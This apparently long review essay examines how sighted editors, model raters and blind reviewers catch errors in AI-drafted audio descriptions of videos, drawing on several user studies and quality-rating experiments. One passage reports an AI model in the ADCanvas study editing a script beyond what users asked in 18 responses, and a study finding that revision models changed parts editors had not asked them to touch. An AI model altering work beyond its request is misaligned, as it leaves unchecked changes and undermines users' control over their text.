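The researchers chose to discuss these errors, and the appendices list examples of edits without counting every error in the drafts. An average of the table's rows would therefore depend mostly on which errors happened to be included.

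### Why editors miss errors

The omission of the baking powder was easy to catch because the reviewer only had to read the screen and notice that the narration skipped a line. To check the turn of the paper, a reviewer has to compare the sheet before and after the movement with a number that sounds reasonable. Participants did correct another line in the origami video, which called a horizontal fold diagonal. That mistake was probably easier to spot because folding a square sheet horizontally makes a rectangle and folding it diagonally makes a triangle, whereas turning the paper doesn't change its shape.

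Knowledge of the subject also matters. The professional describer caught the misplaced circle, though the study doesn't show whether they knew more about neurons or checked more carefully. Participants said the neuroscience video would have been hard to describe from scratch and that the draft gave them something to build on. But a reviewer who depends on the draft to explain a diagram may not know enough to tell when the explanation is wrong.

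Raees, Iwamoto and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with still images in *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures*. They asked 12 university accessibility professionals to describe figures from research on human-computer interaction, a field outside their expertise, with and without ChatGPT. Eleven experts in the field then rated some of the descriptions. The experts preferred the AI-assisted ones and found that those written without AI lacked specific details. The professionals worked faster and felt more confident with AI, but they did little to question or check its output. AI can therefore improve a non-expert's description overall while making the writer more confident about details they can't judge.

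Anchoring could explain both what editors keep and what they fail to add. One participant, editing an unguided draft for *Tangled*, noticed that a hiding character was missing and inserted "The woman is hiding behind the clothes hanger". The woman is Rapunzel, but the participant called her "the woman", as the draft had. Do and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, and they may well be right. But nobody described *Tangled* from scratch, so it's impossible to know whether this participant would have named her without the draft. Another editor working from the same draft did use the names Rapunzel and Flynn.

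The missing baking powder is better evidence because there is a comparison group that worked without a draft. An editor who sees that a step already has a description may assume the step is finished. One participant preferred working without a draft to avoid "bias for observation", but eight others said that drafts helped them notice things they might have missed.

Mack, Cutrell and colleagues (2021) found a similar disadvantage for alt text, the written image descriptions that screen readers speak aloud. People wrote significantly worse alt text when starting from an automatic description than from an empty box.

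A poor draft may also use up the attention an editor needs to find omissions. Do and colleagues suggest this as a reason why only one of six editors restored the baking powder to the unguided draft of the fritters video, compared with five of eight for the other draft. Across the whole study, editors of unguided drafts did have more to correct. But the two fritters drafts were almost the same size, with 24 descriptions each and 307 words in one and 298 in the other, although the unguided draft paused the video seven times instead of once and was missing a second measurement. The difference in how many editors restored the baking powder could also be due to chance, since a gap that large would occur about one time in seven if the drafts were equally good.

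### Errors that editors add

At the end of the fritters video, the guided draft described golden fritters "with chili sauce on a white plate". One editor changed this to fritters "which can be served with ketchup". The video shows a red sauce, and nothing on screen or in the soundtrack identifies it. The model had taken "chili sauce" from the uploader's text, which editors don't see, so the editor replaced a sourced detail with a guess.

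Turning a description into an instruction can also change the facts. A draft for the potato balls described a hand placing one into hot oil, with bubbles around it. A participant rewrote this to begin "Put enough olive oil in a pan" and then told the listener to heat the oil until it bubbles audibly. Do and colleagues give this as an example of adapting the style to a recipe, and instructions are probably more useful to someone cooking along. But the draft did not mention olive oil, and the researchers do not say whether it is in the video.

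Some additions went beyond what the camera shows. One editor described a character in *Tangled* as "afraid that he may wake up at any moment", which interprets the character's state of mind. Traditional guidelines discourage such interpretation, but some recent researchers think it can help listeners. It differs from the ketchup example because viewers can reasonably disagree about a facial expression.

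Editors sometimes removed details that another reviewer might have kept. One deleted the warning "CAUTION: Hot oil may be released when lid is removed from cookware", which the researchers classified as not useful because it was printed on the pan and was not part of the recipe. That classification is debatable because the video is about frying food in hot oil. A professional reviewer might check whether the cook uses the lid before deciding whether to cut the warning.

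The software also caused some faults. After a text edit, RefineAD switched the description to extended playback by default, and describers did not always switch it back when the new text fit the pause, which left listeners with an unintended interruption. Do and colleagues count 13 changes from inline to extended that had no basis in the soundtrack, most of them apparently for this reason. The study did not count all the errors that editors introduced, so it can't show how many fewer errors the finished descriptions had than the drafts.

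### Professionals and novices compared

It would be useful to know how much better professional describers do with the same drafts. In *DescribePro* (Cheema, Elahimanesh and colleagues, 2025), nine professionals and nine novices edited descriptions of videos lasting three to four minutes. The professionals averaged more than 12 years of experience. The novices had never done paid description work, but most had read about the subject, taken a class or researched it, so they knew more than the first-time describers on the university campus.

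Each participant edited one AI draft, one version the research team had revised and one version of their own choice. They could type changes directly or tell GPT-4o what to change. On average, they spent nearly 24 minutes editing the AI draft and about 21 editing the team's version.

Professionals changed the text they were given more than novices did. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, their edited descriptions scored 0.58 for similarity to the original, compared with 0.65 for novices. They more often asked the model to tighten the language or remove unnecessary detail, while novices more often asked it to add something. Professionals accepted 73% of the resulting revisions, compared with 60% for novices.

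None of this shows which group corrected more errors. A professional who changes passive verbs to active ones moves the description further from the draft without making it more accurate. In the earlier *ADx3* study by Do and colleagues, one specialist thought that "just a few tweaks" could take a draft from very good to excellent, and others called the AI's work "good, but not elegant". Reviewers who see a draft this way may spend their time on its style.

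One of the professionals in the *DescribePro* study worried that an editor could overlook an inaccuracy, because it is hard to keep track of a text "when it didn't come from your own mind". Another preferred not to start from a full AI script. But a novice who had missed a basketball on first viewing learned from the draft that it was part of the story. When asked for revisions, the model sometimes changed parts of a description that the editor had not asked it to touch, so editors need to recheck parts they have already checked.

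Cheema and colleagues did not measure catch rates for either group. Apparently no one has published an experiment that planted known errors in draft audio descriptions and counted how many of them novices or professionals corrected. Such an experiment would need several kinds of errors, including omissions, and some correct but surprising lines to show how often reviewers wrongly change them. It would also need a group writing descriptions from scratch for every video. So far, the figures for individual errors come from novices, and the evidence that professionals do better consists of examples such as the misplaced circle.

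### An earlier experiment with blind raters

*Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning to Increase Video Accessibility* (Yuksel, Fazli and colleagues, 2020) reports a study, done before current models existed, in which 22 novices described the same two recipe videos that Do and colleagues later used. Each novice described one video from scratch and edited a machine draft for the other. The drafts were produced by an image captioning model, which processed a few frames per scene, and software that extracted on-screen text. One participant complained that the drafts were vague, with lines like "a bowl was present".

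The drafts still reduced the mean time from 30 minutes to 21, and the novices reported less mental demand, effort and frustration. Most found the drafts useful, although their most common rating for accuracy was neutral.

Twelve blind and visually impaired people then rated the results, without knowing that a machine had helped with any of them. On a scale of one to five, they gave the edited drafts 3.9 for quality, compared with 3.4 for the descriptions written from scratch. They also rated their understanding of the video higher, at 4.2 compared with 3.8. Most complaints about missing on-screen text concerned the descriptions written from scratch.

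The ratings show that listeners preferred the edited drafts, but they are weak evidence that those drafts were more accurate, because the listeners could not check them against the picture. The listeners also rated their own understanding rather than taking a test. Each heard 22 descriptions of the same two recipes in random order, so after the first few they would have known roughly what to expect. This may have helped them notice when a description left out a quantity, but it makes their understanding scores harder to interpret.

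The raters did catch spelling and grammar mistakes that editors had let through. Both sets of descriptions contained them, and the synthetic voice read them aloud exactly as written. Yuksel and colleagues note that the volunteers should have caught these mistakes, but had either missed them in the drafts or typed them in themselves.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether novices remember to include on-screen text. In the earlier one, blind raters complained that people working from scratch left it out, yet 14 of the 16 people who later described the fritter video from scratch mentioned the baking powder. Training may explain the difference, since the earlier group had a short tutorial on the software, whereas the later group received guidelines and an hour of recorded demonstrations. A draft that includes the on-screen text will help an untrained volunteer who wouldn't have thought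 to read it out. But if the draft leaves out a line of that text, it may be worse than no draft for someone who already knows to include it.

### Looking at the video before the draft

Do and colleagues suggest that an editing tool could hide the draft until the reviewer has watched the video once, or highlight the parts that most need checking, but they tested neither idea. Watching first should help with omissions, because the reviewer can note what seems important before reading the model's draft. It would probably help less with the 45-degree turn, which few people would write down on a first viewing.

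Research in a related field gives some support for separating checking from writing. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce very detailed captions, 200 to 400 words long, for training video models. Trained annotators first label visual details that are easy to miss, such as camera shake or on-screen text. A model writes a caption from those labels, and the annotator states what is wrong or missing and how to fix it. The model then revises the caption, and the annotator corrects the criticism until the revised caption is accurate.

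In Cen and colleagues' user study, this method produced more accurate captions than editing by hand, and took less time. They think this is because people can focus entirely on checking while the model writes. However, their annotators had training, screening and incentives for accuracy that would be hard to match on a volunteer platform. Captions for training a model also don't have to fit into a four-second pause.

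Some details remained difficult for people as well as models. Annotators could mistake a person's left hand for the right because it was on the right side of the picture. In an origami or first aid video, that mistake would be as hard for a listener to detect as the wrong angle, and a reviewer would have to work out which way the person is facing to correct it.

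## How reliably people and models rate description quality

A platform that can't have someone check every AI-drafted description could have a model rate them all and send the ones with low ratings to a person for review. That only works if the model's ratings are reliable and the drafts with serious errors get low ratings.

### Comparing raters with experts

Do, Barajas and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same rating task in *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control*. They collected three descriptions of each of ten YouTube videos, one by a volunteer, one by GPT-4o and one by Qwen2.5-VL. The same synthetic voice read all 30, so raters couldn't recognize the volunteers by their voices.

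Three accessibility experts independently scored every description from 1 to 5 on six dimensions. Four were DCMP's criteria other than "appropriate", with "equal" again meaning objective. The other two were timing and the choice between inline and extended description. The researchers used the median of the three experts' scores as the reference score.

Twenty-five other people and 19 models then rated the same descriptions. Four of the people had relevant experience, such as training as describers or teaching students with visual impairments. The other 21 were graduate students without such experience, who first attended an orientation session. People watched each video with the narration playing. The models received the video, a transcript and a file with the wording and timing of each line, so they had to use timestamps to detect things people could hear, such as narration that covers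 dialogue.

### From agreement to proficiency

Raters earned 2 points for matching the reference score, 1 for being one point off and 0 for anything further away. Some descriptions are harder to rate than others, so the researchers used the partial credit model, which Geoff Masters published in 1982, instead of simply adding up the points. The model uses all the ratings on a dimension to estimate each rater's proficiency and each description's difficulty together.

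Proficiency is written θ. Each description has two step difficulties, δ₁ and δ₂. A rater whose proficiency equals δ₁ is equally likely to score the description 0 or 1, and one whose proficiency equals δ₂ is equally likely to score it 1 or 2. Each score has a weight, and its probability is that weight divided by the sum of all three. The table shows the calculation for a rater with θ = 0.5 and a description with δ₁ = −1 and δ₂ = 1, where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x.

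| Score | Weight | Worked example | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 1 | exp(θ − δ₁) | exp(1.5) = 4.48 | 0.55 |
| 2 | exp((θ − δ₁) + (θ − δ₂)) | exp(1.5 − 0.5) = 2.72 | 0.33 |

This rater will most likely be one point away from the experts, and will match them about a third of the time.

### Similar scores, different reasons

Do and colleagues conclude that people and models agreed with the experts to similar degrees, with people slightly ahead on most dimensions. The individual estimates in their appendix suggest that this slightly overrates the models. On accuracy, average proficiency was 0.28 for people and −0.35 for models, and only four of the 19 models beat the median person. On the description in the worked example, the average person would match the experts 28% of the time and be at least two points off 16% of the time, compared with 15% and 29% for the average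 model. On objectivity, the two groups were almost level.

The researchers found the clearest separation between people and models on the choice between inline and extended description, where people averaged 0.31 and models averaged −0.42. The gap in averages was wider for timing, at 0.37 for people and −0.53 for models, partly because three Gemini models did very badly.

A model that understands videos well isn't necessarily a good rater. Seven of the models had published scores on Video-MME, a general test of answering questions about videos, and those with higher scores tended to be worse at rating descriptions (Spearman's ρ = −0.75). GPT-4o mini had the lowest benchmark score of the seven and was the best rater. But with only seven models, a correlation this strong in either direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The correlation also weakens to −0.40 without Gemini 2.5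 Pro and Flash, whose benchmark scores came from their developer. The evidence is too weak to say that better video understanding makes a worse rater, but it is a good reason to test how well a model rates descriptions before relying on it.

The bigger difference was in the reasons raters gave. For one description of the pickle video, a person and Microsoft's Phi-4 both gave 4 for accuracy, matching the experts. The person pointed out that the description didn't mention using a canning funnel. Phi-4's output mentioned "noticeable errors" but didn't name any. Other models gave incorrect reasons. According to Gemini 1.5 Pro, some extended descriptions could have been inline because the dialogue had pauses, but those clips had none.

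The scoring can even penalize a person who finds a fault. One description of the origami video used precise terms for some folds but called others a "slight curve" when they were angular. A person pointed this out and rated the description's consistency 1. Gemini 3.0 Flash mentioned "a minor inconsistency" without saying what it was, and rated it 4. The experts gave it 3, so the model earned one point and the person none.

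The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the quality of the reasons. Giving a reason was optional, so the people who gave one may have been more careful than the rest.

### What a matching score can hide

Do and colleagues acknowledge that a rater can agree with the experts by hedging toward the middle of the scale. Suppose the experts gave 30 descriptions six 5s, fourteen 4s, seven 3s and three 2s. A rater who gave every description a 4 without watching anything would earn 41 of 60 points. In the six examples they published, every model rating was a 3 or a 4, while people's ratings ranged from 1 to 4. Six examples are too few to show how the models used the scale overall, but a platform should check for hedging before trusting high agreement.

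Even a rater who isn't hedging can match the experts' score while missing the error. Suppose the experts give the description of Marta's drill video a 4 for accuracy because it falsely says that she puts on safety glasses. A rater who believes that claim but objects to the stated color of her apron may also give it a 4, and get full marks. If the experts overlook the false claim and give the description a 5, a rater who catches it and gives a 3 gets no marks. Raters can therefore be rated highly proficient in this study even if few of them catch a particular false sentence.

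Some evidence from general video captions suggests that a good overall verdict is a poor guide to whether the details are right. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators corrected captions that six models wrote for 196 short clips. Each caption had a paragraph about the whole clip and a separate timeline that described a few seconds at a time. Of the paragraphs that annotators accepted, 35.1% came with at least one timeline entry that the same annotator rejected. Someone who read only the paragraph would not have known about the faulty entry. This isn't a rate of missed errors, though, because the paragraph can be right when the timeline is wrong, and vice versa.

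The annotators also recorded mistakes about camera work in 12.8% of captions when they went through the timeline, compared with 2.7% when they judged the paragraph. A typical mistake was to describe objects as moving when only the camera moved. Part of the difference comes from the form, which asked about the camera only in the timeline. This suggests that reviewers will find more errors in audio descriptions if they answer specific questions about each line than if they give an overall score.

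### Can models find the errors themselves?

A model that points to the sentence containing an error would be more useful to a reviewer than one that gives a score. Khedia and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the videos, asked it to list the significant defects in each caption, and compared its lists with the annotators' verdicts on the paragraphs. In random pairs of one accepted and one rejected caption, Gemini found fewer defects in the accepted one about 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gemini because it counted defects in the timeline as well as the paragraph.

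A second model, Kimi K3, repeated the exercise on 130 captions. The two models agreed poorly on whether the human annotator had missed something (κ = 0.25), and each found the fewest defects in captions from its own family. Yet annotators rejected Gemini's paragraphs most often of the five models whose captions Gemini judged, at 41.5%. Gemini's captions were also the shortest, which leaves less room for errors, but the result is still a good reason to have different models write and screen descriptions.

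In *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning*, Nakada, Munakata and colleagues (2025) trained models to mark the hallucinated words in one-sentence captions. The best model found 34.3% of the wrong words, and 68.6% of the words it marked were wrong. These models were small and are now old, and current ones may well do better.

However, every caption in the test contained an error, and the published figures imply that about 21% of the words were wrong. When errors are rarer, a larger share of the flags are false alarms. If only 2% of the words in a draft were wrong, and the model flagged right and wrong words at the same rates as in the test, about six out of seven flags would be false alarms. A reviewer might reasonably start to ignore the flags.

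Models do better at checking explicit rules. *AD4EDU* (Psychias and Gao, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 250 pairs of descriptions for university lectures. One description in each pair broke a rule, for example by repeating what the lecturer had said or by not naming what the lecturer was pointing at. GPT-5.5 preferred one description in 72% of the pairs and couldn't separate the two in the rest. When it had a preference, it picked the better description in 88.3% of those pairs, or about 64% of all pairs.

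This is easier than screening a draft, because a real draft doesn't come with a corrected version for comparison. GPT-5.5 also had the on-screen text, the transcript and reference descriptions. In a different part of the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro was given lecture clips and chose between two descriptions. When the researchers swapped the order of the descriptions, it chose the other description in 14.7% of nearly 3,000 pairs.

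Even a reliable error count would not show which errors are dangerous. *VC-Inspector* (2025) trains a model to score captions in which another model has deliberately changed objects and actions. The score falls as more of them are wrong. On such a scale, calling an apron a coat lowers the score as much as saying that a woman switches on a drill when she unplugs it.

### Checking for omissions and bad timing

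One way to look for omissions is to ask questions that a good description should answer. In *REFRAMED*, Sterner and colleagues have a model write multiple-choice questions from the human description of a one-minute section of a film, then test whether a reader can answer them from a different description of the same section. *StoryTeller* (2026) also tests whether a description contains enough information to answer questions about a film.

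For Marta's video, a useful question would be "What does Marta do before she loosens the chuck?" A description that leaves out the plug would fail it, but whoever writes the question has to know that the plug matters. The questions in *REFRAMED* come from a human description, so the method doesn't work for a video that has none. If a model writes the questions from the video instead, it may leave out the plug, just as the model that wrote the draft did. The false line about safety glasses will also pass unless a question is about what Marta is wearing.

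Venugopalan and colleagues measured whether descriptions focused on important events by comparing them with a list of events that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from each video. Professional descriptions scored 0.73, slightly below the 0.76 for descriptions Gemini wrote with the most detailed prompt. The researchers attribute the lower score to details that the professionals noticed but the list left out, such as a truck braking or swerving.

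Timing is more promising because software can measure it without interpreting the picture. In the same study, sighted raters' scores for audio problems tended to be worse when narration overlapped more with speech (ρ = −0.47), and scores for gaps tended to be worse when silences were longer (ρ = −0.42). A platform could use such measurements to flag lines that run into dialogue, but they would not detect a false description that fits its pause.

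The study's model-generated accuracy scores correlated only weakly with blind listeners' accuracy ratings (ρ = 0.24), and with 28 ratings from seven people, that correlation could easily be due to chance. Blind listeners' ratings are also a weak test of accuracy. Some judge models were more lenient than others, so a platform that sends descriptions below a certain score for review would have to reset that threshold whenever it changed judge models.

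### Choosing which drafts a person should see

Do and colleagues suggest using models as a first filter, followed by targeted human review, but they did not test such a system. *SceneTwin* (Mishra, 2026), a student poster, describes an audit tool that also predicts which clips its scoring will handle badly. The tool ranked both known failures of one of its scoring methods at the top of the list for human review. Two cases are far too few to estimate how many failures it would miss, and both were failures to rank descriptions in the right order, not failures to notice a false sentence.

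On this evidence, it is reasonable to use automatic checks to move a draft up the review queue, but not to skip review when they find no problems. A flag is most useful if it points to a specific line and moment that the reviewer can check quickly. Because their models' reasons were so hard to verify, Do and colleagues recommend asking for timestamps or scene references in future prompts.

A platform that releases unflagged drafts without review should at least have people check a random sample of them from beginning to end, because the opening lines may not be representative. In a test of image captions, *HalDec-Bench* (2026) found that the first sentence was less likely to contain a hallucination than the next few. The sample also has to be fairly large. If reviewers check 100 unflagged drafts and find no serious errors, about 3% of all unflagged drafts could still have serious errors,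 and more if the reviewers miss some.

When a reviewer confirms one error, it makes sense to check the rest of that draft closely, because errors tend to cluster. Khedia and colleagues looked at 250 captions with four timeline entries each. If errors were independent, annotators should have rejected all four entries in about four captions, but they did so in 34. Some of this clustering may reflect difficult clips or strict annotators. A single mistake can also affect several entries, as when Gemini misinterpreted a camera movement in a product video and then described the objects' movement wrongly throughout.

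## What blind reviewers and listeners can detect

Blind reviewers can catch any error that conflicts with something they can hear, remember or work out, but not errors that only the picture contradicts. Those include many of the wrong actions and objects in AI drafts.

### Four kinds of evidence

The table sorts errors by the evidence that reveals them. The examples are again invented lines from the video in which Marta changes a drill bit.

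| Evidence | Error in the description | What a listener can tell |
|---|---|---|
| The soundtrack | "Marta loosens the chuck" plays while she says "Never leave the key in" | The narration covers her warning |
| The description itself | "Marta" becomes "Maria" in the third scene | Only one woman has spoken, and nobody has come in |
| General knowledge | "Marta inserts the new bit, then removes the old one" | A chuck holds only one bit at a time |
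| The picture alone | "Marta holds up the worn bit and nods", when she shakes her head | Nothing, because a nod is silent and plausible |

In the first three rows, a listener can compare the narration with Marta's voice, one line of the script with another, or a line with a fact about drills. For the nod, the listener has only the line, and will probably conclude that Marta thinks the worn bit is fine. Even an expert blind reviewer would have no reason to question the line. Catching this error requires sight because the evidence against the line is the movement of Marta's head.

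The row an error belongs in depends on the video and the reviewer. If Marta says "This one's finished" while shaking her head, a listener can tell from the soundtrack that a description of her nodding is wrong. Someone who knows drills may suspect a line that says she loosens the chuck by turning the key clockwise. A reviewer with low vision may see a large gesture but not small print.

Noticing an error is also easier than correcting it. A blind reviewer can tell that Marta and Maria are probably the same woman, but may have to replay her introduction to find out which name is right. If the description puts two steps in an impossible order, the reviewer knows that something is wrong but not what Marta did. The reviewer can still give a sighted colleague a specific line to check.

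Listeners can also notice some omissions. If the narrator describes a hole in a board and nobody has drilled one, a listener knows that a step is missing. But when the description omits on-screen text that nobody reads aloud, the listener has no such clue.

### Blind quality control in practice

Do and colleagues consulted a blind quality-control specialist in commercial audio description for their rating study. She reviewed some of the volunteer and AI descriptions in her own professional format. She found that the narration in a children's video about bald eagles stopped distinguishing between two birds, calling each "a bald eagle", which left the outcome unclear. A *Star Wars* trailer paused several times for descriptions that might have fitted into the existing soundtrack. She also found that the line "She looks at the camera and winks" was slightly mistimed.

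The wording about the eagles doesn't make clear which bird the narrator means. A sighted reviewer might well miss this because the screen shows which one it is, but fixing it requires someone who can see the eagles. Blind listeners can hear the unnecessary pauses. The wink is harder to judge because it makes no sound. The specialist presumably judged the line against the speech or music around it, and only a sighted person could say whether it matched the wink.

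She often found that listeners couldn't use accurate descriptions because the narration covered essential dialogue, music drowned out the narration or the video paused awkwardly. Do and colleagues, however, recruited sighted experts to provide the reference scores, because someone had to check the descriptions against what was on screen. None of the 25 other raters was blind or had low vision, so the study doesn't show how blind and low-vision people would have scored the descriptions.

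Blind reviewers can contribute well before the final check. *Improving Audio Description through Quality Control Reviewers who are Blind* (Sapp, 2023), a talk from the company Bridge Multimedia, lists five points at which they can be involved: guidance before writing begins, input during writing, and reviews of the script, the recording and the finished description. A reviewer who reads the script can ask for a clearer line before anyone records it, but has to hear the finished track to know whether the music is too loud.

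On the podcast *The ADNA Presents* (2025), Serena Gilbert, a blind quality-control specialist whose work includes *The Last of Us*, stresses communication and an understanding of context. *ADCanvas* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quotes another blind specialist, who calls quality control "a conversation" with the writer. In his example, a script mentions a cashmere sweater, and the reviewer might ask why it isn't just a sweater and learn that the cashmere hints at the character's class. A blind reviewer can judge whether that hint justifies the extra word, but not whether the sweater looks like cashmere.

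A blind writer also needs a source of visual information. *When Blind Professionals Make Audio Description, Everyone Sees a Better Story* (Salian, 2026) describes how Nefertiti Matos Olivares worked on the documentary *Say His Name: Five Days for George Floyd* with an all-blind production team. She watched it three times with her sighted sister, who told her what was on screen but made no editorial decisions. Matos Olivares noted the pauses, worked out what she could from sound and context, and prepared questions. On the last viewing, her sister answered them and corrected or added to what Matos Olivares had inferred. She asked, for example, how many officers were holding Floyd down, which she could not have determined by listening.

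### Feedback from sighted and blind reviewers

Before VLMs could write usable drafts, researchers tested whether reviewers could help novices improve their own descriptions. *ViScene* (Natalie, Jarjue et al., 2020) presents a web tool in which reviewers comment on individual lines and a bar turns red when a line is too long for its pause. In a pilot, six students described a 98-second W3C video about color contrast and revised their work a day or two later. The three who received comments from a sighted researcher made about 3.5 changes each, compared with one for the others, and their scripts became more similar to W3C's own description.

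A sighted and a blind member of the research team also judged the scripts. The blind judge did not use DCMP's criterion "equal", because without seeing the video he could not tell whether a script conveyed the program's meaning and intention. He did use a criterion that the researchers defined as "descriptive, objective and accurate", although judging accuracy often requires seeing the video too. The sighted judge considered five of the six scripts descriptive enough, while the blind judge wanted more detail in all of them, including people's clothes, the time of day and whether a scene was outdoors.

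The main study was ten times larger. Natalie, Loh and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficacy of Collaborative Authoring of Video Scene Descriptions*, asked 60 sighted novices to describe videos of three kinds: an explainer about web accessibility, an origami tutorial and a car advertisement. The novices worked with comments from a sighted reviewer, comments from a blind reviewer or no comments. The effects differed by criterion:

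| Criterion | Effect of feedback |
|---|---|
| Descriptive, sufficient, clear, interesting and "referable" | Improved significantly with sighted feedback |
| Learning (conveys the video's intended message) | Improved significantly with sighted feedback, but few scripts met it in any group |
| Objective | Improved most notably with blind feedback |
| Succinct | Often got worse when authors made a description more detailed |

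Blind reviewers helped most with objectivity, even though they can't compare an interpretation with the face on the screen. A listener can hear that a phrase such as "evidently bored" is the writer's opinion rather than a description of what the face is doing.

Individual preferences also affect blind reviewers' judgments. The blind judge in the pilot found the scripts short on detail. In the larger study, the blind evaluator rated descriptiveness and clarity more generously than the sighted evaluators did, but was much stricter about whether a description was interesting. A producer who consults only one blind reviewer may therefore adjust the script to one person's taste.

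Natalie and colleagues conclude that novices using the tool could write descriptions that were descriptive, objective, referable and clear. Their conclusion does not mention accuracy, which was one of their nine criteria. The study is therefore better evidence that feedback improves the writing than that it removes false statements.

### Blind creators who question a model

Li and colleagues built ADCanvas to let blind creators work without a sighted partner. It combines a script editor designed for screen readers with a chat window for questions about the video. Twelve blind and low-vision people, seven of whom had worked professionally on audio description, tried it. They checked a complete AI script for a mug cake recipe, wrote lines to fit marked pauses in a one-minute film, and described a nature documentary clip from scratch.

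One participant found an omission by noticing a gap in the recipe. The script jumped to a finished cake, so he asked how the cook had baked it. The model replied that both cakes had gone into a microwave for 50 to 60 seconds. He then asked whether the video showed a microwave and learned that the instruction appeared only as on-screen text, which the script had left out. He told the model to add it. A listener would not have found the missing baking powder in the fritters recipe from Do and colleagues' editing study this way, because a batter without it sounds plausible.

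Another participant was suspicious of the line "Optional chocolate chips are added" because a picture can't show that an ingredient is optional. When he asked where the chips were described as optional, the model's answer cited line 43 of the script. Its answers included the on-screen words "CHOCOLATE CHIPS OPTIONAL" only after he asked specifically about displayed text. He then changed the line to make clear that the information came from a caption.

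Questioning ADCanvas about a script is not an independent check, because it sends the model the existing script and the earlier conversation along with each question. If the script wrongly says that Marta puts on safety glasses and a blind reviewer asks whether she does, the model receives the false line along with the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the initial script and Gemini 2.5 Flash answers the questions. These models are closely related, so the second may also misread the same frames in the same way.

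Suppose that 50 of 1,000 lines are false. If a second check misses 10% of them, five remain. If the second model instead repeats 80% of the first model's errors, 40 remain, and the reviewer is now more confident in them. These rates are invented, and Li and colleagues did not measure how often the two models made the same mistake.

A better check would be to ask a different developer's model an open question, such as "What is Marta wearing on her face?", without showing it the draft. This keeps the draft and the wording of the question from influencing the answer, though different models can still make the same mistake. Matos Olivares's sister was a stronger check because she looked at the screen herself.

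Participants could also check the model by comparing its answers with sounds, such as running water when a man washes his face, and by playing each line with the soundtrack to hear whether it fit. But the researchers had chosen videos with little dialogue, so there were few spoken clues. Some participants took extra detail in an answer as a sign that a line was right, which is weak evidence because a model can add detail to a false answer as easily as to a true one.

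These checks could not verify some facts. The short film is about objects that look like faces, including a pair of slippers, but a listener cannot tell from the soundtrack whether they do. One participant, who considers ethnicity crucial to a description, asked the model about the main character's ethnicity. It refused to answer, but when he asked about skin tone instead, it answered "light to medium". In one of his lines the character is described as "a white man", which neither response establishes.

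Two of the researchers reviewed the model's 68 answers about visual content and found false information in four, or 6%. With so few answers, the 95% interval runs from 2% to 14%. If errors are independent, someone who asks 12 questions about a video at that rate has a roughly even chance of getting at least one false answer. Li and colleagues see the result as evidence of high accuracy, which is fair for a single answer but less reassuring for a whole script.

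Participants readily noticed when the model did not do what they had asked. This happened in 18 responses, and in most of these the model went beyond the request, for example by editing the script in reply to a question. "Whoa...I did not tell you to do that", one participant said. Such edits also put accuracy at risk, because a change that the creator doesn't notice leaves an unchecked line in the script.

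### What listeners notice and trust

Listeners who only want to watch a video will usually check less than a creator does. In *Describe Now*, Cheema, Seifi and Fazli (2025) let 20 blind and low-vision people press a key whenever they wanted a description of a short video. GPT-4 Vision had written the descriptions in advance. The researchers found a few errors before the study and left them in to see how they would affect listeners.

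In the second half of a cooking video, for example, the descriptions misidentified pork ribs as chicken wings. A description of a film clip began "Same as description 5". Participants remarked on both errors, and neither required sight to detect, because the presenter explained the recipe aloud and the reference to description 5 made no sense to listeners without a numbered list. Participants requested descriptions at different moments, so they did not all hear the same lines, and the researchers do not report what share of those who heard an error noticed it.

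Listeners can also doubt a correct description. One participant heard a dog described and suspected that the AI was "calling something else a dog" until they heard a dog mentioned in the video itself. Listeners can't use the soundtrack to confirm a silent dog in the background.

Another participant worried that when short descriptions mentioned on-screen text without reading it out, they might be omitting a "secret formula" that sighted viewers could see. The listener at least knows from such a description that something is missing. One participant with some sight already used magnification or text-recognition software to read on-screen text, which is a more independent check than asking the description model again. Cheema and colleagues recommend human verification for critical information and wherever listeners can't tell from the soundtrack whether a description is correct.

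*ViDscribe* (Cheema, Elahimanesh and colleagues, 2026), a later and longer study, let eight blind people choose their own YouTube videos. They used a website that described the videos with Gemini 3 Pro and answered questions about them, and they could change settings such as the length and frequency of the descriptions. The participants watched 81 videos over at least five days. On a five-point scale, they rated customized descriptions 4.32 for effectiveness and 3.97 for enjoyment, compared with 4.00 and 3.45 for default descriptions.

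Participants rated the accuracy of the answers to their questions lower, at 3.27. The researchers think this was probably because some people had to rewind or rephrase a question, since the model received only a few frames from around the moment they asked it. Users notice that kind of failure immediately. But when one participant asked about the color of a cot, a confident wrong answer would not have made them rewind or rephrase, and might well have earned a high rating.

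At the end of the week, the ratings suggested that participants trusted the descriptions, and six of the eight would recommend the system. Cheema and colleagues treat this trust as a reason for caution, citing earlier research in which people trusted longer descriptions more, whether or not they were accurate. They suggest flagging some videos for human review.

### What satisfaction ratings measure

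A listener can understand a false description. If the narrator wrongly says that Marta puts on safety glasses, the listener can still picture the scene, follow the lesson and give the description the top score. Scores for understanding or satisfaction therefore fall when a line is confusing, but not when it is clear but false. The same limit applies to the blind raters' preference for edited drafts in Yuksel and colleagues' study.

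Ratings also reflect what listeners would have had without the description. *The Potential of a Visual Dialogue Agent* (Stangl, Ihorn and colleagues, 2023) tested an older system that combined automatic descriptions with a program that answered questions. The comprehension score was 2.27 with no support and 4.15 with the two AI tools, even though only 48.2% of the answers to 625 questions were accurate. In a case study, 19 of 39 automatic descriptions were fully accurate. When people had revised the descriptions, the score for the combined system rose to 4.54. Most of the improvement came from having any description at all, and a platform could not have told from the 4.15 score how many errors remained. To find out, someone has to compare the descriptions with the picture or test listeners on what the picture shows.

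Ratings are much better evidence about pace, length and enjoyment, because these depend on the audience's experience. The American Council of the Blind (ACB) gives examples of bad timing that listeners notice, such as narration over dialogue, a joke that reaches them after everyone else has laughed and a jump scare that the narrator gives away. A sighted reviewer already knows what is on the screen, so they may not realize how much a badly timed line spoils.

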